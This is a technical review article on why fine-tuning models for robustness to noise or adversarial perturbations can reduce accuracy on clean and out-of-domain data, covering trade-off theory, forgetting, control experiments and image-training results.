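# Loss of accuracy on clean and out-of-domain data after fine-tuning for robustness

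## What robustness fine-tuning is and which losses it can cause

Robustness fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained model on noisy or adversarially altered inputs so that it can handle them. The tuned model often does worse on other data. It may lose clean accuracy, which is accuracy on unaltered inputs, and it may do worse on data that differs in source or style from the tuning data. Researchers explain the loss in two ways. One is the robustness–accuracy trade-off, in which requiring a model to be robust lowers its clean accuracy, whether or not it had earlier training. The other is forgetting, in which later training makes a model lose an ability it had before.

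Before fine-tuning, a model learns general features from a large and varied dataset, a stage called pretraining. The image model in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025), for example, was pretrained on 14 million pictures in 21,843 classes. In fine-tuning, a developer continues training the model on a smaller dataset for a particular task, such as telling bird species apart. Li and colleagues studied ordinary fine-tuning, which uses unaltered examples of the task. Ordinary fine-tuning can also damage a model, and much of the difficulty in this subject is separating its effects from those of the noise added for robustness.

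### Random noise, natural corruptions and adversarial perturbations

Random noise alters an input without regard to its content or to the model. In an image, it may add a small random number to every pixel. For text, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, either replaced each character with a random one or removed each word, with a fixed probability called the noise level. The damage at a given noise level can depend heavily on the type of noise. Nine models that judge how similar two sentences are kept 87–89% of their clean score when 10% of the words were removed, but only 51–63% when 10% of the characters were replaced. Tao and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces a model processes. One wrong character can make it split the whole word differently.

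Natural corruptions imitate the damage that occurs to inputs in everyday use. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced a test set of images with 15 types of corruption at five severities each, including motion blur, fog, frost and compression artefacts. In text, the equivalents are typos from hitting a neighbouring key and scanning errors such as "m" for "rn". In speech, they are street noise, wind and background chatter.

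An adversarial perturbation is a change that an attacker computes against a particular model, within a set limit, to cause the most error. It can be too small for a person to notice and still turn a correct classification into a wrong one. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as a classifier's average accuracy over the corruptions it is likely to face, and adversarial robustness as its worst-case accuracy for changes within a small limit. They also cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on one type of blur did not carry over to other blurs. Robust accuracy therefore means little unless the noise or attack and its strength are specified.

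### The two training objectives

Training on random noise minimises an average. In the formulation of Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, with the symbols slightly simplified, the aim is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim r}\big[L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\big]\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ is its correct label, and $D$ is the distribution these pairs come from. The model's parameters $\theta$ are the numbers that training adjusts. The loss $L$ grows as the model's prediction gets further from the correct label. The noise $\delta$ is random, with a known distribution $r$, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. The goal of training is to find the parameters with the lowest average loss over examples and noise.

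Adversarial training replaces the inner average by a maximum. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the objective its standard form:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\,\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The set $S$ contains every change that the attacker may make. For images, these are usually the changes that move no pixel value by more than some limit, written as a fraction of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. A common limit is 4/255. In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the change in $S$ that raises the loss most, while in the outer problem the trainer looks for parameters that keep that highest loss low.

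Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate the solution with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD computes how the loss changes with each pixel's value, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and brings the image back into $S$ if it has left. After several rounds, the training algorithm updates $\theta$ on the resulting image in the usual way.

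Text needs a different set of changes, because a word can't be shifted by a small numeric amount such as 4/255. In *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?*, Dong, Lin and colleagues (2021) let the attacker swap words for synonyms. The first part of their loss penalises wrong answers on the clean text. The second is the KL divergence between the model's predictions on the clean and altered text, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from the other. A weight β on the second part sets how much robustness counts.

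If all the noise lies within $S$, its average loss cannot exceed the maximum loss over $S$, so a model with a low worst-case loss also has a low average loss. The reverse does not hold, and Robey and colleagues note that training on random noise fails to make classifiers sufficiently robust to small perturbations. The min–max objective is stricter, and there is reason to suspect that it causes a larger loss of accuracy.

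### Forgetting

Forgetting became a research problem in 1989, when the psychologists McCloskey and Cohen taught a small neural network the 17 single-digit addition problems that include a 1, and then the corresponding problems with a 2. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that accuracy on the old problems fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth. Researchers call forgetting this severe catastrophic, in contrast to the gradual forgetting seen in people who learn one list after another.

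A network that scores zero on a task may still retain some of what it learned. French also describes networks that seemed to have forgotten their first task completely but then relearned it very quickly, although later work found cases where more had been lost. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines forgetting by behaviour, as a change in the model's outputs on earlier data. Accuracy tests can detect such a change, but they cannot establish that the information has gone from the parameters.

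### Four test results and a control model

A study of robustness fine-tuning needs four test results: accuracy on clean and on altered inputs, each inside and outside the fine-tuning domain. Clean accuracy inside the domain shows how much accuracy the model lost on the task itself. Accuracy on altered inputs from the same domain shows whether the model became more robust. If it lost clean accuracy and gained no robustness, it was trained badly. For the other two results, researchers use an out-of-domain test set, with data from a different source or style. Li and colleagues, for instance, fine-tuned a model on a single visual domain and tested it on others, where the same kinds of objects appear in another style, such as sketches instead of photographs.

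Even all four results, before and after, do not isolate the effect of the noise. If a model loses ten points outside its domain after fine-tuning on noisy text, it might have lost eight of them after fine-tuning on clean text too. Tao and colleagues fine-tuned the last four layers of already trained language models on pairs of clean and noisy text, and accuracy on downstream tasks fell to near 0%. With steps a tenth of the size, the models kept their clean accuracy but gained only marginal robustness. Tao and colleagues call the collapse catastrophic forgetting, which may well be right. But they give no result for the same recipe on clean text, so we can't tell how much of the collapse came from the noise and how much from large steps on a few layers.

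The remedy is a control: a second copy of the original model, fine-tuned in the same way, on the same examples, for the same number of steps, without the noise. With "noise-tuned" standing for a model after robustness fine-tuning of any kind, the loss then splits into two parts:

accuracy(original) − accuracy(noise-tuned) = [accuracy(original) − accuracy(clean-tuned)] + [accuracy(clean-tuned) − accuracy(noise-tuned)]

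The first bracket is the loss from ordinary fine-tuning, and the second is the added loss from the noise. The equation is true by arithmetic, whatever causes the losses, and applies to each of the four test results separately. The following table uses invented numbers for illustration, with accuracies in per cent. A negative loss is a gain.

| Test inputs (invented numbers) | Original | Clean-tuned | Noise-tuned | Total loss | Loss from ordinary fine-tuning | Added loss from noise |
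|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, in domain | 70 | 90 | 86 | −16 | −20 | 4 |
| Altered, in domain | 40 | 55 | 78 | −38 | −15 | −23 |
| Clean, out of domain | 80 | 74 | 65 | 15 | 6 | 9 |
| Altered, out of domain | 50 | 45 | 52 | −2 | 5 | −7 |

Comparing only the original and the noise-tuned model doesn't isolate the effect of the noise. On clean inputs from the domain, accuracy rises by 16 points, which hides a 4-point loss from the noise. On clean inputs from other domains, accuracy falls by 15 points, but 6 of those points come from ordinary fine-tuning.

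Often the original model has no score to compare with the fine-tuned model's. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, gave each image model a new output layer with random initial values, as is usual when the new task has different classes from pretraining. Before fine-tuning, such a model identifies aircraft types no better than chance, so the loss from ordinary fine-tuning is undefined on that task and only the added loss from robust fine-tuning can be measured. Models with usable zero-shot accuracy, meaning accuracy on a task for which they had no training examples, don't have this problem. CLIP, which matches images with written descriptions, is one of them, so its losses under adversarial fine-tuning can be measured directly.

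In studies that ran the control, the added loss on clean inputs ranges from none to large. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of text-based decision models, compares fine-tuning with typing noise in half of the training items against the same recipe without noise. Clean accuracy was 0.3 points higher with noise in both Portuguese and English, and the uncertainty intervals allow for a loss of at most 0.2 points. In a separate experiment with a control, Tao and colleagues added character noise to the instruction tuning of two language models and tested each on two tasks. They describe clean accuracy as within a point of the control, but their figures match that description in only two of the four comparisons. In the other two, the noise-tuned model is 3 and 4 points worse.

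The image models of Ngnawé and colleagues, trained with the min–max objective, did much worse. Across two models and five datasets, a perturbation limit of only 1/255 lowered clean accuracy by up to 14% compared with ordinary fine-tuning, and at 4/255 the smallest drop was 10%. Worst-case training may reduce accuracy more than training with random noise, but the comparison is only suggestive because these studies also differ in the kind of data, the models and the tasks.

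### What the added loss can contain

The added loss from fine-tuning for robustness may include forgetting as well as the trade-off, because noise may push a model further from its starting point than clean data would, and so make it forget more. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on film reviews and measured how far its parameters moved from their pretrained values. When they raised β, which increases the weight on robustness, the distance at the end of training grew. The distance also kept growing throughout adversarial fine-tuning, which they note often needs several times as many steps as ordinary fine-tuning. If a control stops early because clean data are easier to fit, the added loss will include the effect of those extra steps.

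Distance in parameters is weak evidence of forgetting, as Dong and colleagues concede, because a small change in parameters can damage a model's outputs more than a large one. Their measurement does show that the clean-tuned and noise-tuned models may end up at different distances from the original, so we can't assume that the added loss is purely a trade-off.

Part of the added loss can also come from a delay in learning the new task, which is neither trade-off nor forgetting. In experiments by Ngnawé and colleagues, models began to learn it almost at once in ordinary fine-tuning. In robust fine-tuning with a perturbation limit of 4/255, validation accuracy stayed below 5% for about 10 passes through the data on a dataset of varied everyday objects, 25 on car models and more than 30 on aircraft. The longer the delay, the lower the final clean accuracy. If training ends before a model has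 learned the task properly, a longer or gentler schedule might have prevented much of the loss.

### What each explanation predicts

Under the trade-off explanation, accuracy falls because of the problem the model has to solve. An ordinary classifier needs a boundary that separates the data points of two classes, but a robust one, as Robey and colleagues illustrate, must also take account of a neighbourhood around every point. Where the neighbourhoods of two classes overlap, no boundary can satisfy both. Because this does not depend on earlier training, the loss should also appear in models trained from scratch on altered inputs, and proofs in simplified settings confirm that it can. Training from scratch is the clearest test for a trade-off because the model has no earlier training to forget. However, a loss in such a model shows only that a trade-off exists, not how much of the loss in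 a fine-tuned model has the same cause.

If forgetting causes the loss of accuracy, the loss should be greatest outside the fine-tuning domain, because the new training data don't reward the model for keeping abilities they never exercise. The loss should also shrink with replay, which mixes earlier training data, or substitutes for them, into later training. In one experiment by Marek and colleagues, a small language model learned four tasks in turn, including addition and sorting digits, and lost the earlier ones completely. When it also trained on examples of the old tasks that it had generated itself, it lost nothing. It is reasonable to infer that replay would work as well in robustness fine-tuning, but this needs its own test because the experiment didn't involve noisy or adversarial inputs.

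This test can mislead because replayed examples are usually clean, so mixing them in also reduces the share of altered inputs in training. Clean accuracy might then recover because the model is being trained less for robustness, which would fit the trade-off explanation. A recovery is evidence of forgetting only if robust accuracy holds up at the same time.

Model size is also a poor guide to whether a loss comes from a trade-off or from forgetting, because both explanations predict larger losses in smaller models. Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify clean images, so a trade-off could reduce accuracy more in small models. Marek and colleagues found that a model with little spare capacity cannot take in new data without overwriting old knowledge, even with replay. If replay fails to prevent a loss in such a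 model, forgetting may still be the cause.

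## Proofs in simplified models that robustness can cost accuracy

To study whether robustness itself lowers accuracy, theorists have invented data simple enough that they can work out the best classifier exactly. Nobody can prove that it does for a large network and real photographs, because nobody can write down the distribution that photographs come from. In some of the simplified problems, robustness lowers clean accuracy however much data there is. In others, the loss comes from having too few examples and shrinks as more are added.

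### One reliable feature and many weak ones

The best-known proof comes from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. Each input has a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance, and $d+1$ features:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim N(\eta y,\,1)$$

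The first feature is reliable but imperfect. Each of the others is a Gaussian (bell-curve) variable with variance 1 and mean $\eta y$, which is shifted very slightly from zero towards the label.

With $p=0.95$, $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=3/\sqrt d=0.03$, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has the same mean, $0.03y$, but a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time. The reliable feature alone is right 95% of the time, so using the weak features gives higher clean accuracy.

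Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to $2\eta=0.06$, which is small compared with the weak features' standard deviation of 1. Subtracting $0.06y$ from each weak feature moves its mean from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, the mean it would have under the opposite label. The average of the weak features then predicts the wrong label 99.87% of the time. A change of 0.06 cannot flip the sign of the reliable feature, which is $+1$ or $-1$, so a classifier that uses only that feature scores 95% on both clean and attacked inputs.

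One might hope that a cleverer classifier could have both, but the theorem rules this out. If a classifier's clean accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, its robust accuracy against this attacker is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

To prove this, let $e_r$ be the classifier's error rate on clean inputs whose first feature is right, and $e_w$ its error rate on clean inputs whose first feature is wrong. Its overall clean error is $p\,e_r+(1-p)\,e_w$. After the attack, an input whose first feature is right looks exactly like a clean input of the opposite class whose first feature is wrong. The classifier assigns such inputs to the opposite class except in a fraction $e_w$ of cases, so it labels only that fraction of the attacked inputs correctly. By the same reasoning, it correctly labels a fraction $e_r$ of the attacked inputs whose first feature is wrong. Its accuracy under this attack is therefore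 $p\,e_w+(1-p)\,e_r$, which is low when the classifier makes few mistakes on clean inputs.

With $p=0.95$ and a clean error of 1%, $e_w$ is at most $0.01/0.05=0.2$, and robust accuracy is at most $19\times 0.01=19\%$. A classifier with 96% clean accuracy can reach at most 76% robust accuracy. At 95% clean accuracy the bound is 95%, and a classifier that uses only the first feature achieves this, so the bound is tight there.

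The theorem applies to every classifier, regardless of its size or how much data it was trained on. It requires $p<1$ because, if the first feature always matched the label, a classifier could use that feature alone and have perfect clean and robust accuracy.

Adversarial training still gains more accuracy under attack than it loses on clean inputs in this model. Tsipras and colleagues also prove that a standard type of linear classifier, trained on clean data, scores above 99% on clean inputs and below 1% on attacked ones when $\eta$ is at least $4/\sqrt d$ and $p$ is at most 0.975. The adversarially trained version scores $p$ on both. With $p=0.95$, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by about 5 points and raises accuracy under attack by about 95 points.

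As a partial check against real data, Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to distinguish handwritten fives from sevens. The classifier trained on clean images assigned weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label. The adversarially trained classifier assigned no weight to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold that depended on the strength of the attack. This matches the mechanism in the theorem, but the task was easy enough for a linear classifier.

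One objection to applying the theorem to photographs is that perturbations within the usual limits are meant to be invisible. A person still names the object correctly, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust must exist. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score below the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle features that people ignore. They add that a network may depend on such features even where a perfect robust classifier exists, and would lose accuracy if training made those features unusable. This second reply may well be true of real networks, but they didn't prove it.

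### Random noise in the same model

The attack succeeds because it pushes all the weak features the same way. Independent random noise pushes some up and others down, and most of it cancels in the average. Suppose the noise adds an independent Gaussian amount with variance $\sigma^2$ to each feature. The average keeps its mean of $\eta y$, while its variance grows from $1/d$ to $(1+\sigma^2)/d$, so its accuracy on noisy inputs falls only to

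$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\eta\sqrt d}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function, the probability that a standard Gaussian variable lies below a given value. With $\sigma=1$, about 17 times the attacker's limit of 0.06, the average is still right 98.3% of the time. Training on such noise gives a model no reason to drop the weak features, and a model that keeps them keeps its 99.87% on clean inputs. The theorem therefore doesn't by itself explain why clean accuracy might fall after training on random noise.

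This result depends on the noise being independent across features. If the noise instead adds the same random amount, with a standard deviation of just 0.06, to all the weak features, it doesn't cancel out in their average, which is then right only 69% of the time. The best classifier for these noisy inputs almost always follows the reliable feature, and its clean accuracy is about 95%. So random noise can produce the same trade-off if it shifts many features together. Fog and lighting changes are more like this shared noise than like separate noise in every pixel, because they alter whole regions of an image at once.

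### Natural error, boundary error and the TRADES loss

A classifier can fail on an attacked input in two ways. It may have been wrong about the clean input already, or it may have been right but with a decision boundary so close that the attacker can push the input across. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, write this as

$$R_{\text{rob}}=R_{\text{nat}}+R_{\text{bdy}}$$

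Robust error is the sum of natural error, the error on clean inputs, and boundary error, the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly but an attacker can make it mislabel. In the example above, the averaging classifier has a natural error of 0.13%, and almost all its other inputs count as boundary error. The classifier that uses only the reliable feature has a natural error of 5% and no boundary error.

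Zhang and colleagues give a starker example. They divide the line from 0 to 1 into strips as wide as the largest change the attacker can make to an input, and alternate the labels from strip to strip. The most accurate classifier follows the strips and makes no errors on unaltered inputs, but the attacker can change its answer on every input by moving the input into a neighbouring strip. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, but the attacker can't change its answers. Its robust error is therefore 50% instead of 100%, and no classifier has a lower one. The example is extreme because the attacker can change the correct label, which an invisible change to a photograph is not supposed to do.

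From the split they derive a training loss called TRADES. The classifier outputs a score $f(X)$, whose sign is the predicted label, and $\phi$ is a loss that gets smaller as its argument grows:

$$\min_f\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\,\phi\big(f(X)\,Y\big)+\max_{X'}\,\phi\big(f(X)\,f(X')/\lambda\big)\Big]$$

The first term is small when the score on the clean input $X$ agrees with the label $Y$. The second is small when the scores on $X$ and its worst altered version $X'$ agree, whether or not they are correct. Lowering $\lambda$ gives more weight to robustness relative to accuracy. In the striped example, the solution tends to the constant classifier as $\lambda$ approaches zero and to the most accurate one as $\lambda$ grows without limit. The loss that Dong and colleagues used on text has the same two-part form.

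The split holds for any classifier on any data, so it cannot be evidence of a trade-off. Depending on the data, a model may be able to reduce its boundary error without raising its natural error. If it can't, a term with an adjustable weight only lets a developer choose how to balance the two errors.

### Correctly labelled extra examples can raise clean error

In both of these constructions, no classifier is both fully accurate and robust. The objection about human vision suggests that a classifier for photographs could be both, so Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) asked in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* whether training for robustness can reduce accuracy even when the best possible predictor is also robust. They found that it can if data are scarce.

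In one example, the true function is a staircase. Almost all inputs are whole numbers and the output equals the input, apart from some noise, so a straight line fits nearly all the data. The few remaining inputs lie slightly to either side of a whole number and have the same output as that number, which makes each step flat. Ordinary training on 40 examples finds the straight line and has low error. Robust training on the same examples must also fit the flat parts, and the resulting staircase is badly wrong between the steps it has seen. With 25,000 examples, the robust predictor is close to the true staircase and has lower error than the ordinary one. If the true function is flat everywhere, robust training helps at every sample size, because the robust solution is then the simple one.

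In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), the same group worked out exactly when this happens in linear regression without noise. The model has more weights than examples, so many choices of weights fit the data perfectly, and training picks the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, called the minimum-norm solution.

A linear model with three features shows the effect. The true weights are $(1,0,\theta_3)$, and the features are uncorrelated with mean zero. The first two have variances 1 and 8. The only original example is $(0,0,1)$, which fixes the third weight but doesn't constrain the other two, so the minimum-norm solution sets them to 0. Adding the example $(1,1,0)$ with its correct output, 1, requires the first two weights to sum to 1, and the minimum-norm solution makes each of them $1/2$. The clean error is the sum of each weight's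 squared error multiplied by the variance of its feature, so it rises from 1 to 2.25.

| Training examples | Fitted weights | Clean error |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, θ₃) | 1 × 1² + 8 × 0² = 1 |
| (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0) | (½, ½, θ₃) | 1 × ½² + 8 × ½² = 2.25 |
| The same two and (1, −1, 0) | (1, 0, θ₃) | 0 |

The added example halves the error in the first weight but introduces an error in the second, which was correct before. The second feature also varies much more than the first. With these true weights, the clean error rises whenever the second feature's variance is more than three times the first's. If the variances were equal, the added example would reduce the clean error from 1 to 0.5. A third example removes the error because the data then determine every weight.

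Adversarial training adds altered examples with correct labels in much the same way, and so does training on random noise. Raghunathan and colleagues note that the extra points may come from an attack or from random sampling, and in the staircase simulations random sampling also raised the clean error when the training set was small. Scarce data can therefore explain a loss of clean accuracy after training on random noise, which the theorem about weak features cannot.

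A shortage of data can also cancel the benefit of robust training. In *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) study linear classification with fewer examples than features, where one feature determines the label and the attacker alters only that feature. They prove that training with a larger perturbation limit raises both the clean error and the error under attack. The attack makes the useful feature look weaker, so the classifier puts more weight on features that separate the few training examples by chance. If a fine-tuned model loses clean accuracy without becoming more robust, the cause may therefore be too little data rather than a fault in the training procedure.

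The evidence on real images is more mixed. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training narrowed as the training set grew. Both models fitted their training images perfectly, including the attacked ones, so the network was large enough to fit the data. But even with the full training set, clean accuracy was 87.3% after adversarial training and 95.2% after ordinary training, and the claim that more data would close the gap is an extrapolation. On handwritten digits, Tsipras and colleagues found the opposite trend. Adversarial training raised clean accuracy when there were few training examples and lowered it when there were many. Raghunathan and colleagues found no such loss on the digits and attribute the difference to better starting values for the weights. If they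 are right, poor optimisation can account for part of a measured trade-off.

### Robust self-training

If a lack of data causes the drop in accuracy, more data should fix it, and the new examples may not need human labels. In robust self-training, a developer trains an ordinary model on the labelled data and uses it to label a large set of unlabelled inputs. The developer then trains a second model on both sets, with one loss term for the clean inputs and another for their altered versions.

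Raghunathan and colleagues prove that this prevents the loss of clean accuracy in noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data. The second model's clean error is no higher than the first model's, and its robust error equals its clean error. The unlabelled inputs help because they show how much each feature varies, and so which mistakes in the weights most increase the error.

In the three-feature example, the method picks the weights that fit the added example while changing the first model's predictions on ordinary inputs as little as possible. It therefore minimises $\theta_1^2+8\theta_2^2$ subject to $\theta_1+\theta_2=1$, which gives weights of 8/9 and 1/9. The clean error is $(1/9)^2+8\,(1/9)^2=1/9$, compared with 2.25 for the minimum-norm solution with the same labelled examples.

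The CIFAR-10 results were encouraging but fell short of what the theorem predicts, and they are now mainly of historical interest. The networks were trained from scratch with a perturbation limit of 8/255, and the self-training runs used 500,000 unlabelled images.

| Training method (CIFAR-10, 2020) | Unlabelled images | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 95.2 | 0.8 |
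| Adversarial training | No | 87.3 | 45.8 |
| TRADES | No | 84.0 | 55.4 |
| Ordinary self-training | Yes | 96.4 | 0.3 |
| Robust self-training, adversarial loss | Yes | 91.8 | 58.5 |
| Robust self-training, TRADES loss | Yes | 89.7 | 63.1 |

Without unlabelled images, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 points. With them, robust self-training was 4.6 points less accurate than ordinary self-training on the same images, which is the fair comparison. So the extra data removed a little over two-fifths of the loss. We can't tell from these results whether still more data would remove the rest or whether it is a trade-off that no amount of data removes.

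The loss also depends on the type of alteration. When the attacker could only rotate images by up to 30 degrees and shift them by about a tenth of their width, robust training raised clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%, and robust self-training raised it to 95.8%.

Accuracy under attack can require more training data than clean accuracy. *Robust Alignment* (2026) restates a theorem by Schmidt and colleagues about a model in which a linear classifier can reach a given clean error with one labelled example. To reach the same error under attack, any learning method needs about $\sqrt d/\log d$ times as many examples, where $d$ is the number of features. The theorem concerns the data needed for robust accuracy and does not imply any loss of clean accuracy.

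### In-context learners and the geometry of decision boundaries

Two papers from 2026 extend the theory and at first seem to disagree. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) studies models that learn a new task from labelled examples in the prompt, without changing their parameters. A simplified transformer first trains on many related classification tasks, with an attack on the input it must classify. Its robust accuracy on new tasks of the same family then approaches the best possible, even though the examples in the prompt are clean. A transformer pretrained without attacks generally cannot achieve this.

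In these tasks, each class follows a Gaussian distribution. The theorem shows that robustness reduces clean accuracy if and only if the features that separate the classes differ in variance. When they do, adversarial pretraining leaves the clean error above its minimum, even with unlimited tasks and unlimited examples per task.

This can be seen in an example with two features that both have mean $2y$, with variances of 1 and 9. Clean accuracy is highest, at 98.2%, when the classifier weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance, a ratio of 9 to 1. This makes the classifier very sensitive to changes in the first feature. Against an attacker who can move the input a distance of about 1.96, the best weights have a ratio of 2 to 1, and clean accuracy falls to 95.2%. If the variances were equal, the best weights would be equal with or without the attacker, so robustness would not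 reduce clean accuracy.

Kumano also trained more realistic six-layer transformers on image tasks with classes they had not seen before. Adversarial pretraining lowered clean accuracy on the Tiny ImageNet dataset from 77.4% to 67.0% and raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8%. On the Caltech-256 dataset, clean accuracy fell by only 3.4 points, about as much as it varied between runs.

*On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion for the case where the classifier can take any shape and data are unlimited. If the perturbation limit is $\varepsilon$, the decision boundaries of the most accurate and most robust classifiers lie within a constant times $\sqrt\varepsilon$ of each other, or within a constant times $\varepsilon$ if the most accurate classifier's boundary is smooth. The two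 classes are almost equally likely near that boundary, so moving it slightly reduces clean accuracy only a little.

The bound derived above applies to every classifier, including flexible ones, although Morris and colleagues describe the construction of Tsipras and colleagues as a result about linear classifiers and argue that flexible classifiers escape the conflict. The two results are compatible because Morris and colleagues keep the data fixed and let the attack shrink, whereas the earlier theorem assumes an attack of at least $2\eta$. If we cut the attacker's limit in the first example from 0.06 to 0.01, the averaging classifier keeps 97.7% accuracy under attack and hardly any conflict remains. Kumano's result is also compatible, because an accuracy loss that never reaches zero can still be very small.

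The geometric result helps only if the attack is small enough, and how small depends on the constant. In the smooth case the constant typically grows in proportion to the number of features, and an image has thousands. With a finite sample, the guarantee requires on the order of $\varepsilon^{-Cd}$ examples, where $d$ is the number of features and $C$ is between 1.5 and 3. For ten features, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $C=2$, that is $10^{20}$ examples, far more than a fine-tuning dataset contains.

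### What the models leave out

None of these models includes the forgetting of earlier knowledge. The theorems about weak features and decision boundaries concern the best classifier for a distribution, regardless of how it is found. In the regression, training starts with no information about the first two weights, and Kumano's transformer keeps its parameters fixed after pretraining. Papers on fine-tuning still cite the proofs. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026), for example, gives the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues as one explanation of the trade-off. Zhao's survey of deep learning theory, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), lists as open questions whether robust training can keep useful but fragile features, and which guarantees still hold after pretraining.

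Pretraining complicates the regression example because the loss of accuracy can then involve forgetting. Suppose a pretrained model already has the weights $(0,0,\theta_3)$, and a developer fine-tunes it by gradient descent on the added example $(1,1,0)$. The first two weights increase equally until they sum to 1, and training stops at $(½,½,\theta_3)$. The clean error rises from 1 to 2.25, as before, but this time the model has forgotten something, because its second weight was correct before fine-tuning and is wrong afterwards.

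If the developer uses replay and mixes in one earlier example, $(0,1,0)$ with output 0, the weights become $(1,0,\theta_3)$ and the clean error drops to zero, while the model still fits the added example. The same earlier example would help a model trained from scratch just as much, because it supplies information that the other data lack. If replay restores clean accuracy and leaves robust accuracy intact, that is therefore evidence against a trade-off in which no classifier can be both accurate and robust, but it doesn't show whether the model had forgotten something or had never had enough data to learn it.

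## Experiments that vary the amount of noise in image training

To measure the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy on real photographs, researchers train copies of one classifier at several noise levels, keep the rest of the training setup fixed, and plot both accuracies against the noise level. For Gaussian noise, the level is the standard deviation σ, usually with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. If clean accuracy falls as the noise increases, the noise is very probably the cause, because nothing else has changed. Researchers can run the same experiment on text by varying the share of altered characters or words.

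Most of these experiments train the classifier from scratch, so forgetting can't explain a loss of clean accuracy. The loss may come from a trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy, from too few images, or from too little training.

### Noise strength and the share of noisy images

In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) varied both the strength of the noise and the share of training images with noise. They trained a small network, ResNet-18, from random starting weights on CIFAR-10. They used three strengths and nine shares, from 0% to 100%, and repeated each run ten times. Without noise, the network was about 93% accurate.

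With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1, clean accuracy stayed roughly stable regardless of the share of training images that were noisy. At σ = 0.3 and 0.5, clean accuracy fell as the share of noisy images rose. The loss therefore starts somewhere between σ = 0.1 and 0.3.

The type of noise mattered too. Salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did little harm to clean accuracy, which was about 92% when the noise affected 5% of pixels and 91% when it affected 20%. Clean accuracy was also around 92% with light blur, but it dropped by around 20% with the two stronger blurs.

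The network trained only on clean images scored about 25% on images with the strongest salt-and-pepper noise. Training with noise in 10–20% of the images raised this to about 91%. Shares above about 10% added little more robustness and, with strong noise or blur, lowered accuracy on clean images.

However, each noisy image in this experiment replaced a clean one. With 75% noisy images, only 11,250 of the 45,000 training images were clean, and with 100%, the network was tested on clean images without having trained on any. Some of the loss at high shares of noisy images may therefore come from a lack of clean examples. Keeping all 45,000 clean images and adding noisy copies would separate this effect from that of the noise itself.

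### Training from scratch on ImageNet

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), Ford, Gilmer and colleagues trained an Inception v3 network from scratch on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs usually sorted into 1,000 classes. They added noise to each image, with its strength σ drawn at random between zero and a maximum.

| Maximum σ in training | Clean accuracy, training images (%) | Clean accuracy, test images (%) | Accuracy on noisy test images (%) |
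|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.5 | 75.9 | – |
| 0.1 | 90.8 | 75.5 | 73.9 |
| 0.2 | 89.9 | 75.2 | 70.9 |
| 0.4 | 87.7 | 74.2 | 65.2 |
| 0.6 | 86.1 | 73.3 | 59.7 |
| 0.8 | 84.6 | 72.4 | 54.0 |

Clean test accuracy fell at every step, by 3.5 points in total. The test noise also gets stronger from row to row, so the last column does not show that more training noise makes a model less robust.

Clean accuracy on the training images fell by 6.9 points, about twice as much as on the test images. Scarce data alone can't explain a loss on images the network had trained on, though it did cause the loss in the regression examples of Raghunathan and colleagues. The network may have lacked the capacity or training time to learn both clean and noisy images, or there may be a real trade-off between accuracy on the two.

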